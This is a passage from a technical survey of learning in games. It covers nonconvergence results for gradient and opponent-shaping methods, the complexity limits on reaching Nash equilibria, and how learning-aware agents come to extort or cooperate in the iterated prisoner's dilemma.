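The theorem does not determine which failure a given method will show, so Letcher ran experiments on methods including LOLA, SOS, competitive gradient descent and consensus optimisation. With a learning rate of 0.01 and starting points drawn from a standard normal distribution, all 1,000 runs ended in cycles. The losses can instead diverge if the learning rate is too large, and consensus optimisation converges to the strict maximum if its stabilising term is too strong.

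### A minimum that almost nobody reaches

The first game has no minimum, but Theorem 2 shows that adding one need not make reasonable gradient methods settle. Letcher changes the game only inside a small disc around the origin, turning its strict maximum into a strict minimum, the strongest kind of stable fixed point. The game still has no other fixed points.

Outside the disc the gradients are unchanged, so a method that never enters it behaves as it did in the first game. Letcher argues that for a reasonable method, the probability of coming within a distance δ of the origin shrinks to zero as δ does. The probability that the players miss the disc can therefore be made as close to 1 as desired by shrinking the disc, and players who miss it cycle or diverge. For example, small naive steps near the disc lead outwards, so only players who start inside it can reach the minimum. With a radius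 of 0.01 and standard normal starting points, about one pair in 20,000 starts inside.

The disc depends on the method, its settings and the distribution of starting points, so the theorem does not provide one game in which every method fails to settle. The losses also have a kink at the edge of the disc.

Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, gives a smooth zero-sum game in which either player would reach its best response by gradient descent from any starting point if the other stood still. The game has a single equilibrium, and players who start near it converge to it, but naive learners who start anywhere in a certain region farther away circle it forever. The proof covers only infinitely small steps, though Mourrat expects the result to hold for finite ones. Researchers have proved convergence in games of this type for modified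 rules in which one player learns much faster than the other.

### A zero-sum game in which every rule cycles

Theorem 3 concerns specific methods, including LOLA, in a simpler game:

L₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4 = −L₂.

A zero-sum game can't be coercive, since one player's loss falls as the other's rises. Here each player's loss still tends to infinity if that player's own parameter does and the other's stays fixed. The simultaneous gradient is

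ξ = (y − x + x³, −x − y + y³).

At a fixed point, both components are zero. Multiplying the first equation by x and the second by y and adding gives x⁴ + y⁴ = x² + y². Since x⁴ + y⁴ is at least half of (x² + y²)², x² + y² is at most 2. Multiplying the first equation by y and the second by x and subtracting gives x² + y² = xy(y² − x²). The right-hand side is at most a quarter of (x² + y²)², so x² + y² is at least 4 unless both variables are zero. The origin is therefore the only fixed point.

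At the origin, H has rows (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so uᵀHu = −(u₁² + u₂²) and the point is a strict maximum. Close to it the cubic terms are negligible, and a naive step takes (x, y) to

(x + α(x − y), y + α(x + y)).

The squared distance from the origin grows by a factor of (1 + α)² + α² = 1 + 2α + 2α². The same calculation for the other rules gives the following factors, which hold near the origin when the steps players predict are the same size as the steps they take.

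| Rule | Factor | At α = 0.01 | At α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 1 + 2α + 2α² | 1.0202 | 1.2200 |
| LookAhead and SOS | 1 + 2α + 2α⁴ | 1.0200 | 1.2002 |
| LOLA | 1 + 2α − 2α² + 8α⁴ | 1.0198 | 1.1808 |

SOS and LookAhead share a row because SOS switches off almost all shaping near a fixed point. All three factors exceed 1 for every positive α, so the players spiral outwards under every rule.

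LookAhead lowers the naive factor by about 2α² and LOLA lowers it by about 4α², both here and in the bilinear game, L₁ = xy and L₂ = −xy. In the bilinear game, either reduction was enough to bring the factor below 1, because the naive factor was only 1 + α². Here the naive factor also includes the term 2α, which comes from the maximum at the origin and is far larger than either reduction when steps are small.

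LookAhead players would converge to the origin if they predicted long enough steps. For example, if they predict steps of 2 but take steps of 0.1, the factor is 0.9 and they converge. But each player is then at a local maximum of its own loss, which a reasonable method must avoid.

The spiral ends in the ring between distances 1 and √2 from the origin, where the players keep circling. The dot product of their position with the gradient, xξ₁ + yξ₂, equals x⁴ + y⁴ − (x² + y²), which is negative within distance 1 of the origin and positive beyond √2. Small naive steps therefore lead outwards in the inner region and inwards in the outer one.

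Letcher proves that, in this game, the parameters of naive learning, LookAhead, LOLA, SOS and six other methods stay bounded but almost surely never converge when step sizes are small enough. The result covers LOLA because its shaping term equals H_oξ in two-player zero-sum games, so LOLA can also converge only where ξ = 0. Naive learners cycle too, so the opponent models did not cause the failure. The result is consistent with the local guarantee for SOS because the game has no stable fixed point.

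### Why nothing measures progress

Games have no single loss that measures progress for all players. Some other quantity might still always decrease during learning. For example, the length of ξ decreases under naive learning in strictly convex games if the steps are small.

Letcher shows that, in the first and third games, no reasonable method that keeps the parameters bounded has a measure of progress. Such a measure is a continuous function of the parameters that is bounded below, never rises after an update, and stays the same only if the update leaves the parameters unchanged.

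1. The measure falls along the run and is bounded below, so its values converge.
2. The parameters are bounded, so they return again and again to the neighbourhood of at least one point. By continuity, an update at that point leaves the measure unchanged, so the method rests there.
3. A reasonable method rests only where ξ = 0, which in these games means the origin.
4. Since the parameters can accumulate nowhere else, they converge to the origin, a strict maximum. A reasonable method almost surely does not do this.

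The contradiction is easiest to see on a closed loop. A quantity that fell at every step would be lower when the players returned to their starting point, but it must have the same value there as before.

The argument applies to particular games, and others do have measures of progress. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) find a related obstacle in a game with many first-order equilibria, points where no player can improve its payoff to first order by changing only its own parameters. The game is zero-sum with quadratic payoffs, and each player has three parameters between 0 and 1. Its first-order equilibria form a closed loop of six edges and one separate point. They prove that no continuous update rule can leave every equilibrium unchanged and also bring all starting points close to the set of equilibria within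 some fixed number of steps. Roughly, one cannot squash a solid box onto a loop without tearing it if every point of the loop has to stay in place. The obstacle remains under small changes to the payoffs.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because a fixed number of steps is a strict requirement. Even gradient descent on a single loss with two separate minima fails it, since players who start near the ridge between the minima can take arbitrarily long to leave. Soleymani and colleagues also exclude only measures of progress that are zero at every equilibrium and positive elsewhere, whereas Letcher's corollary excludes all measures of progress. Their theorem does not rule out random or discontinuous rules, or rules that pick out one equilibrium. However, adding random noise does not always make a method settle. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (2020) shows that noisy gradient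 methods can converge to cycles that contain no fixed point.

### Do practical games behave this way?

All these games are artificial, and most have one parameter per player. Letcher leaves open whether large games such as GANs behave the same way, and hopes that they have good fixed points that attract from far away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still lists the question as open. Reports of what happens in practice also differ. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) describes cycles and other failures to converge as common in GAN training, while Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, write that simple gradient methods frequently converge in games between neural networks.

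The most direct measurements are older and come from *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019). Berard and colleagues trained GANs on a toy distribution and two standard image collections, then examined the best parameters from each run. The gradients there were small, and the eigenvalues of H mostly had positive real parts, as they do at a point that attracts naive learners. Many also had large imaginary parts, which make learners rotate as they approach. So real GANs rotate but mostly seem to settle. However, Berard and colleagues computed only the largest eigenvalues, so they could have missed a weak unstable direction.

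The points that Berard and colleagues found were not local Nash equilibria, because the generator could have lowered its own loss with the discriminator held fixed. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) reports that when the generator was optimised in this way, the objective fell quickly and the generated pictures lost all their quality. Berard and colleagues therefore appear to have found practical examples of fixed points that attract learners without being Nash equilibria.

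A convergence guarantee that holds only near equilibrium may be of little use early in training. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) proved in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that a GAN converges if it starts near its equilibrium and the loss penalises steep slopes in the discriminator's output on real images. But training with this penalty soon diverged on a test set with 1,000 kinds of image, however strong the penalty. When they penalised steep slopes on generated images too, training became stable and the generator produced all 1,000 kinds. This fix changed the losses and didn't require either network to model the other's learning.

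Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove global convergence for a class of zero-sum games between two-layer neural networks. The loss is convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's, but not in the weights being trained. With random starting weights and alternating updates, gradient learning reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability, but the required network width grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

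Whether agents settle when they learn by playing against themselves seems to depend on the game. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) trained naive agents and then measured how often a newly trained opponent could beat them. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, the opponent's win rate fell steadily from 52% to 28%, which suggests that the agents were converging. It fell only from 90% to 82% in Connect Four and from 97% to 93% in Othello. Naive agents also oscillated in a zero-sum version of the Coin Game. The study is small, and an agent that stays easy to beat is not necessarily cycling. In 11 × 11 Hex, for instance, every method stayed easy to beat, probably because the game was too hard for the learner.

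In Savcı's tests, when naive agents did badly, pulling each agent's policy towards an average or a recent copy of itself usually helped. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) found something similar on a larger scale in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, using 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, such as a version of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's marks. Ordinary policy-gradient methods, tuned to include a reward for randomness and a limit on the size of each update, did at least as well against a worst-case opponent as methods built on fictitious play and other game-theoretic procedures.

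## Whether anticipation can produce convergence in general

Letcher's games need not have an equilibrium. In a finite game, where each player has a finite list of actions and may randomise among them, Nash proved that at least one equilibrium exists. Learning rules can still fail to reach one, and theorists have traced this failure to what the players know about each other, the shape of the set of equilibria, and the difficulty of computing an equilibrium.

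### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Naive learning and fictitious play are uncoupled. The restriction is natural because other players' actions are much easier to observe than their payoffs.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, even among games that have only one. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that depend only on current strategies, and its definition of convergence requires small deviations from the equilibrium to die out at an exponential rate. The result holds whether or not the players are trying to raise their payoffs.

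One of their two examples is James Jordan's three-player game. The players stand in a circle, and each chooses A or B. A player earns 1 by choosing differently from the next player, and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses A half the time.

Suppose player 3 earns 1.1 instead of 1 when it plays A against B. Player 3 is then indifferent only if player 1 chooses A with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. In the new equilibrium, player 1 uses that probability and the others stay at one half. A rule that converges in both games must therefore leave player 1 at rest at 0.524 in the new game. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it there in the original game when the others are at one half. The same holds for every probability close to one half. Player 1 therefore never corrects its deviation, and by the same argument neither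 do the others.

The matrix that gives the rate of change of each player's deviation from equilibrium in terms of all three deviations has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Deviations die out exponentially only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which would make the sum negative, so exponential convergence is impossible. For naive learners the eigenvalues are −2 and 1 ± i√3, and the players spiral away from the equilibrium.

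LOLA uses the opponent's loss, so it is not uncoupled and the theorem does not apply to it. However, a short calculation shows that it still fails in Jordan's game. Player 1's payoff depends on player 2, but player 2's next step depends only on player 3, so the shaping term is zero and LOLA is the same as LookAhead. Player 1's forecast of player 2 uses player 3's strategy, not player 1's, so the diagonal stays at zero however far ahead the players predict. A model helps here only if it accounts for a player's influence through the other two players and back to itself. The competitive gradient descent update does this because it is equivalent to LookAhead carried to every order, and it converges in Jordan's game once its step size exceeds ½.

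### Adding memory and a forecast

Hart and Mas-Colell pointed out that their equations let players use only as much of the past as current strategies contain. Shamma and Arslan (2005), in *Dynamic fictitious play, dynamic gradient play, and distributed convergence to Nash equilibria*, studied players who observe each other's actions but not each other's payoffs, and gave them a memory. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, describe a simple rule of this kind. If p lists what each of a player's actions currently pays, the player keeps a running average z that follows p:

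dz/dt = λ(p − z).

The quantity λ(p − z) approximates the rate at which the payoffs are changing. The player responds to p + γλ(p − z), a forecast of its payoffs γ units of time from now. Such a rule is called anticipatory. It is also "higher-order", meaning that the player keeps track of variables besides its strategy. A forecast one discrete step ahead equals the current payoffs plus their latest change, the same correction that optimistic gradient methods use.

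The player still uses nobody else's payoffs, yet anticipatory rules can reach the equilibrium of Jordan's game. A calculation for gradient learners shows when this works. Suppose that without forecasts a small deviation grows at rate a while rotating at rate b, so the eigenvalues are a ± bi. If a is positive and λ is large enough, forecasting makes the deviation shrink when

a/(a² + b²) < γ < 1/a.

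A shorter forecast is too weak to offset the growth, and with a longer one the players overreact to each other's latest changes.

| Game | Growth rate a | Rotation rate b | Forecast lengths that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, winning 1 or losing 1 | 0 | 4 | Any |
| Jordan's game | 1 | 1.73 | 0.25 to 1 |
| Jordan's game with payoffs tripled | 3 | 5.20 | 0.083 to 0.33 |
| Two players who earn 1 if their actions match | 2 | 0 | None |

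In matching pennies, even the smallest amount of anticipation produces convergence, which is why LookAhead does so well in zero-sum games of this type. In Jordan's game, the forecast must look at least a quarter of a time unit ahead. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is more than 25 steps, so the one-step optimistic correction is far too small.

With a forecast length of ½, the players converge in the original game but not after its payoffs are tripled, even though tripling changes neither the equilibrium nor anyone's incentives. Toonsi and Shamma prove more generally that for any higher-order gradient rule, some rescaled version of Jordan's game has an equilibrium that the rule cannot reach.

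Memory can also help players who experiment at random. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that if a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, an uncoupled rule that recalls the last two periods can find one with probability one. Recalling only one period is not enough in every game. But in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) prove that it is enough in nearly all games with such an equilibrium and no tied preferences, provided there are many players relative to the number of actions each has. Under their rule, each player switches to a best response with some probability each period and otherwise repeats its last action. The share of games where this might fail shrinks exponentially as players are added. These players reach equilibrium without forecasting anything, though Johnston and colleagues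 don't estimate how long it takes.

### Designing a memory for one equilibrium

Fully mixed equilibria, in which every player randomises over all its actions, are harder to reach because at such a point no player has a reason to choose the exact probabilities that keep the others indifferent. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, prove that learning rules with memory can converge to these equilibria too. Their theorem covers finite games and requires the equilibrium to be regular, meaning roughly that different small changes in the players' strategies always produce different changes in relative payoffs. For each such equilibrium there is a higher-order uncoupled rule that converges to it from nearby starting points, and the rule still works if the payoffs change slightly.

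The proof treats learning as a problem in feedback control, the engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. The game is a system that tends to move away from equilibrium when near it, and each player is a separate controller that measures only its own payoffs and adjusts only its own strategy. Toonsi and Shamma pass the payoffs through a filter that removes any constant part, so the filter's memory has no effect once payoffs stop changing, and the equilibrium remains a resting point. Control theorists already knew conditions under which several controllers with separate measurements can jointly stabilise a system, and a regular equilibrium meets them.

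The theorem is weaker than its wording might suggest, because the coefficients of each memory depend on the game. The players do not use each other's payoffs while they learn, but whoever chooses the coefficients needs that information. The result is also local, and it includes no estimate of how close to equilibrium the players must start. However, it does not require players to know the payoffs their unused actions would have given. Toonsi and Shamma extend it to players who see only the payoff they receive in each round, and these players converge with positive probability.

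### Why some equilibria need an unstable memory

In the last game in the table, two players each earn 1 if their actions match. Besides the two equilibria where they agree on an action, there is a mixed one where both choose each action half the time. If both lean slightly towards the same action, each has a reason to lean further, so they move away from the mixed equilibrium in a straight line. There is no rotation for anticipation to damp, so no forecast length makes them converge to the mixed equilibrium.

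Other kinds of memory can hold the players at this equilibrium, but only if the memory is internally unstable, meaning that it can keep growing even when its payoff inputs are constant. If every eigenvalue of a system has a negative real part, the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues, is positive when the number of variables is even and negative when it is odd. Because the memory has no effect at constant payoffs, the determinant of the whole system is that of the players without memory times that of the memory alone. The players without memory have two variables and a matrix with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0). Its determinant is −4, but convergence with two variables requires a positive determinant. Adding a stable memory, whose determinant has the correct sign for its own number of variables, therefore leaves the determinant of the whole system with the wrong sign.

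In Toonsi and Shamma's example, two players who both start at 75% on the first action settle at the mixed equilibrium of 50%. But the same rule behaves absurdly if player 1 faces constant payoffs of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The player's memory grows until it outweighs the payoffs, and the player ends up always choosing the second action. AWESOME guarantees a best response to opponents who settle down. This rule gives up that basic property to reach an equilibrium worth ½ to each player. Agreeing on either action is worth 1, so it is better not to converge to the mixed equilibrium in this game.

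The problem does not affect every mixed equilibrium. A stable memory is enough for convergence in a broad class of zero-sum games. Toonsi and Shamma also give a coordination game with three actions per player where an ordinary anticipatory rule reaches the fully mixed equilibrium. However, by the formula above, the eigenvalues they report imply that the longest workable forecast in this game is only 3% longer than the shortest.

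The same signs explain why no single rule can work in every game. In one example, four players each have two actions and watch one other player. Players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1 if they match the action of the player they watch and 0 otherwise, while player 4 earns 1 if it differs and 0 if it matches.

- In the circular game, player 1 watches player 2, who watches player 3, who watches player 4, who watches player 1.
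- In the paired game, players 1 and 4 watch each other, and so do players 2 and 3.

Each player's payoff table is identical in the two games, which differ only in who affects whom. Choosing each action half the time is an equilibrium of both. Without memory, the determinant is 16 in the circular game and −16 in the paired one. The players have the same memories in both games, so the determinant of the whole system also changes sign between them, and the players can converge exponentially in at most one. Toonsi and Shamma prove this for four players with any even number of actions and for a wide class of smooth higher-order rules.

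### A game that defeats rules with full information

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not apply to players who know everyone's payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, found a limit that also applies to these players. Their theorem covers any rule that sets the players' next strategies as a continuous function of their current ones, without randomness or memory. The rule may use all the payoffs in any way.

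The proof needs only one game, which Kohlberg and Mertens introduced in 1986. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game is degenerate, meaning it has more ties between payoffs than a game with randomly drawn payoffs would. If the column player chooses Centre, for instance, the row player gets 0 whatever it does. Because of these ties, the equilibria form a continuous loop. The loop runs from Top–Left through Top–Right, Middle–Right, Middle–Centre, Bottom–Centre and Bottom–Left, then back to Top–Left. Along each of its six edges, one player shifts probability between two actions while the other keeps playing the same action.

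The set of all strategy pairs is a solid four-dimensional shape without holes, but the loop has a hole in the middle. If the loop attracted every starting point in the required sense, it would have to share certain topological features with that set. It does not, so some starting points must stay away from the loop. Soleymani and colleagues' obstacle to stable learning, described above, rests on a similar mismatch.

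The result depends heavily on the required sense of "attracted", which is far stricter than reaching some equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues count a rule as convergent only if its chain recurrent points are exactly the Nash equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if the players can return to it by following the rule with arbitrarily small errors along the way. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that even in this game a trivial rule always reaches an equilibrium by picking one in advance and moving straight to it.

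That rule does not count, because it fails whether or not the players stop at the equilibria they meet on the way to Top–Left. If they stop, small errors could carry them along the loop, away from Top–Left, and then off it, after which they would walk back and start again. Points off the loop would then be chain recurrent without being equilibria. If the players instead walk through the other equilibria without stopping, those equilibria are not recurrent. The theorem rules out a learning process whose long-run behaviour matches the full set of equilibria, so it does not matter to a player who would be content with any one of them.

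Milionis and colleagues extend the theorem to approximate (ε-Nash) equilibria. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they calculate that the obstacle persists up to an ε of about 0.09. It also affects a set of games with positive measure, so it is no longer confined to exact ties. But the extension uses the same strict definition, which now requires the recurrent points to be exactly the approximate equilibria. Most games near the original have no ties, and in those games a rule can converge to exact equilibria, which are also approximate equilibria.

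### Steps that are too hard to compute

In non-degenerate games, which are almost all games, convergent rules exist even under the strict definition. Milionis and colleagues construct one by choosing an equilibrium and moving every strategy pair straight towards it, at a speed that falls to zero at every equilibrium. This requires finding an equilibrium first, and no known algorithm does that efficiently for all games. The problem is complete for a class called PPAD, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. PPAD would then equal P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers expect that the two differ.

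Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether a convergent rule can be "locally tractable", meaning that the players can compute each step in polynomial time, even if the number of steps is exponential.

| Convergent rule | Consequence if it were tractable |
|---|---|
| Walks straight to one chosen equilibrium | P = PPAD |
| Divides the strategy space into regions with different target equilibria | NP = RP |
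| Any rule with a measure of progress that is also easy to compute | PPAD = CLS |

NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, and RP contains those that a randomised algorithm can solve efficiently with errors in one direction only. CLS is a class of search problems inside PPAD in which a measure of progress guides the search. Most specialists would be surprised if NP = RP or CLS = PPAD, as they would be if P = PPAD.

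The first result has a short proof. A single step of the rule gives a direction, and the chosen equilibrium must lie on the line in that direction. Biggar and colleagues show that an algorithm can search any line for equilibria in polynomial time, so one step that was easy to compute would be enough to find an equilibrium. The third result is closest to Letcher's argument about measures of progress. In Letcher's games, no such measure exists for a reasonable method with bounded parameters, whereas in the setting of the third result one can exist, but computing it together with the steps is apparently too hard.

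A tractable rule might still converge without an easily computed measure of progress. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a locally tractable rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium exists for every game, then P = PPAD. They leave the conjecture open and explain why the usual kind of proof is unlikely to settle it. Such a proof would query the rule at a modest number of points and compute an equilibrium from the answers. But an adversary could answer every query with a tiny step in a standard, easily computed direction. The adversary could afterwards describe a convergent rule that agrees with all the answers, so the answers would reveal nothing about where the equilibria are. A proof would therefore probably have to use the way the rule is computed.

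### What a better opponent model can supply

A forecast can damp rotation even when an agent knows only its own payoffs, as in Jordan's game, although the forecast's length has to suit the game. An agent that knows all the payoffs can also compute an equilibrium and play its part, as AWESOME does. However, a perfect model of the other players does not make that computation any easier. LookAhead and LOLA need little computation for each step when the agents have exact derivatives. If the conjecture is true and P differs from PPAD, no continuous, memoryless rule whose steps need little computation can reach equilibrium in every finite game, however accurately it predicts the opponent. The conjecture does not cover rules that use randomness or memory.

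Modelling the opponent also does not determine which equilibrium the agents should aim for. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria but cannot be relied on to reach Nash equilibria, in which the players randomise independently. They suggest, half seriously, a conservation law for coordination, under which either the equilibrium concept or the learning process must include it. The successful methods described so far fit this pattern. AWESOME agents compute the same equilibrium in advance, Leike and colleagues' Bayesian players consult the same oracle, and Toonsi and Shamma's players have memories designed for the same game. Agents that know each other's payoffs perfectly but share nothing of this kind can still aim for different equilibria.

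## Cooperation and extortion among agents that shape learning

An agent that influences how another agent learns can try to steer it toward the equilibrium the first agent prefers. LOLA tries to do this one learning step at a time, while later methods plan over dozens of steps. Some of these later methods produce lasting cooperation, and others leave the opponent worse off than if it had always defected.

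### A game played over learning

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats shaping as a separate game, called the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is a whole episode of the ordinary game. The state is both players' current policies, a move is the choice of one's next policy, and the reward is the return from the episode played with that policy. Between steps, the opponent updates its policy by whatever rule it uses.

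If the opponent's learning rule never changes, the meta-game has only one player. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning then applies again. The opponent's policy keeps changing, but the way it changes is a fixed part of the environment that the agent can learn.

An agent's best response in the meta-game may not be a best response in the underlying game. In the earlier market, two firms sell x and y units at a price of 3 − x − y, and each makes one unit at the only Nash equilibrium. If firm 1 instead makes 1.5 units forever, as a leader would, a naive firm 2 learns to make 0.75, and firm 1 earns 1.125. Their outputs then stop changing, but this is not an equilibrium of the market, because firm 1 would earn about 1.27 if it cut its output to 1.125 and firm 2 stayed at 0.75.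 In practice, firm 2 would respond to the cut by learning to make more. As long as firm 2's steps are small, no plan earns firm 1 more in the long run than holding at 1.5, so holding is a best response in the meta-game.

When both players shape each other's learning, the meta-game resembles a repeated game, because each player can make its future policies depend on the other's past ones. The meta-game can therefore have many equilibria, as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma does.

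### Training an agent to shape

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, trains a neural network to play the meta-game. In small games, the network receives both players' policies and outputs the agent's next policy. It is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the total reward over a run of 100 updates. M-FOS therefore doesn't need LOLA's second derivatives or a description of the opponent's learning rule, but it does need opponents to practise against. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used to reproduce M-FOS in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD), training takes about four million complete learning runs.

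Two M-FOS agents can also train against each other. They avoid the infinite regress of higher-order LOLA because each learns within a larger game instead of calculating what the other will do. Lu and colleagues warn that this learning is unstable and depends heavily on where it starts, so they first pair each agent only with naive learners, then gradually replace these with the other M-FOS agent. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), training against naive learners commonly produces exploitation, while training the two agents together produces reciprocity.

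*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies the design with a method called SHAPER. A single recurrent network chooses the actions itself and keeps its memory across episodes, so it can detect signs that the opponent is learning.

COALA-PG, the method of Meulemans and colleagues, corrects an error in how such agents assign credit. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of games played in parallel. Suppose there are 100 games, and the shaper gives up 1 point by cooperating in one of them. This slightly changes the learner's next update, and the shaper then earns 0.02 points more in each of the 100 games. The total gain is 2 points, so cooperating is worthwhile. A method that follows only the game in which the shaper cooperated counts a loss of 1 point and a gain of 0.02, so it trains the shaper to defect.

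With B parallel games, COALA-PG therefore multiplies the gradient for each action by

(1/B) × [remaining reward in this episode of this game + later reward in all B games]

and sums the results over the batch. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this gives the correct gradient on average, and they show that M-FOS gives the current episode too much weight. The theorem is about the direction of each step when the other agents are naive learners. It does not say that learning converges, or that the learners who are being shaped do well.

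### An extortion strategy in numbers

Extortion is the best strategy against a naive learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Press and Dyson discovered in 2012 that some fixed strategies force a linear relationship between the two players' rewards, so that the extorter takes the larger share of any gain while the other player still does best by cooperating.

A simple case shows how this works. With the rewards used so far (−1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection), a player's average reward per round is −2, plus twice the fraction of rounds in which the other cooperates, minus the fraction in which it cooperates itself. Suppose player 1 never cooperates after player 2 has defected, and cooperates with probability p after player 2 has cooperated. If player 2 cooperates in a fraction q of rounds, player 1 cooperates in a fraction pq, whatever pattern player 2 follows.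 The average rewards are

player 1: −2 + (2 − p)q

player 2: −2 + (2p − 1)q.

If p is above ½, player 2's reward rises with q, so its best response is to always cooperate. With a discount factor of 0.96, p must be above about 0.52. The table shows what the players then earn.

| p | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Player 1's gain over mutual defection, as a multiple of player 2's |
|---|---|---|---|
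| 1 (tit-for-tat) | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.8 | 7 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | Player 2 gains nothing |

This pair of strategies is not an equilibrium of the IPD, because player 1 could earn 0 by always defecting against an opponent who always cooperates. A shaper has a reason not to always defect, since a learning opponent would soon defect as well.

Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS was, to their knowledge, the first method to learn such a strategy. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that M-FOS begins with tit-for-tat tactics, which teach the naive learner to cooperate. Over a full run, M-FOS averages −0.51 per round and the naive learner −2.14, and Lee and colleagues closely reproduced these figures. The learner does worse than it would by always defecting, which guarantees it at least −2. No fixed strategy could hold a learner below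 −2 once it had found its best response, so M-FOS must be exploiting the learner's delay in adapting. M-FOS gets a high average reward by making the learner worse off, and play does not converge to an equilibrium of the IPD.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

If shapers learn to extort, it is puzzling that they often cooperate with each other. Meulemans and colleagues propose an explanation, which Weis and colleagues set out in three steps:

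1. An agent that trains against naive learners learns to extort them, which pulls it away from constant defection.
2. When two extorters meet and both keep learning, each pushes the other to cooperate more.
3. A population that mixes naive learners with shapers supplies both pressures.

The middle step works only if both agents keep learning. Two fixed extorters of the kind in the table end up defecting permanently, because neither ever cooperates after the other has defected.

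A calculation with slightly more general strategies shows where the push comes from. Let each player cooperate with probability a after the other has cooperated and b after the other has defected, and call the difference r = a − b its responsiveness. If player 1 cooperates in a fraction x₁ of rounds, player 2 cooperates in a fraction b₂ + r₂x₁. Player 1's average reward is therefore

−2 + 2b₂ + (2r₂ − 1)x₁.

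Player 1 gains by cooperating more if player 2's responsiveness is above ½, and by defecting more if it is below ½. Extorters have learned to keep their responsiveness above ½ because naive learners would otherwise not cooperate with them. Two extorters therefore give each other an incentive to cooperate, even though neither has fairness as a goal.

Suppose both players start with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. Each cooperates a third of the time and earns −1.67. If player 1 alone raises a to 0.9, its reward rises to −1.64 and player 2's to −1.57. If player 2 does the same, both earn −1.5. If both keep raising a to 1, they cooperate in the long run and earn −1 each.

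Raising b also makes a player more cooperative, but it lowers the player's responsiveness. If a player becomes so forgiving that its responsiveness drops below ½, its partner learns to defect. Naive learners in the population counteract this drift because they reward only players who remain responsive. This may be why a mix of naive learners and shapers works better than shapers alone.

### Inference within a single game

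Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in 2026 without building any shaping into the learning rule. Their agents were small recurrent networks that played the IPD in episodes of 100 rounds and remembered the whole episode. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against fixed memory-one strategies with random probabilities. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced and had to infer it from play.

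Each agent therefore learns on two timescales. Within an episode, it works out how its opponent behaves and adjusts its own behaviour, as a naive learner does over many updates. Between episodes, training changes its weights, and it can learn to exploit how other agents adapt within an episode.

Both Predictive Policy Improvement and a standard actor-critic method, in which each agent simply maximises its own return, led the learning agents to cooperate with each other over 10 random seeds. Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the training setup at a time. The agents fell into mutual defection without the random fixed strategies, and also when they were told at the start of each episode whom they faced, including the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy.

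The second failure is unusual because a perfect opponent model made the outcome worse. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to adapt during the episode, so the other agent cannot shape its behaviour, and neither has a reason to become responsive to the other.

Weis and colleagues also tested each step of the mechanism separately. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies and confirmed that it found good responses within an episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned extortion. Finally, they let two extorters train against each other. The pair moved to cooperation when trained with Predictive Policy Improvement. They also moved towards cooperation at first with the actor-critic method, but some of the five runs later fell back to mutual defection.

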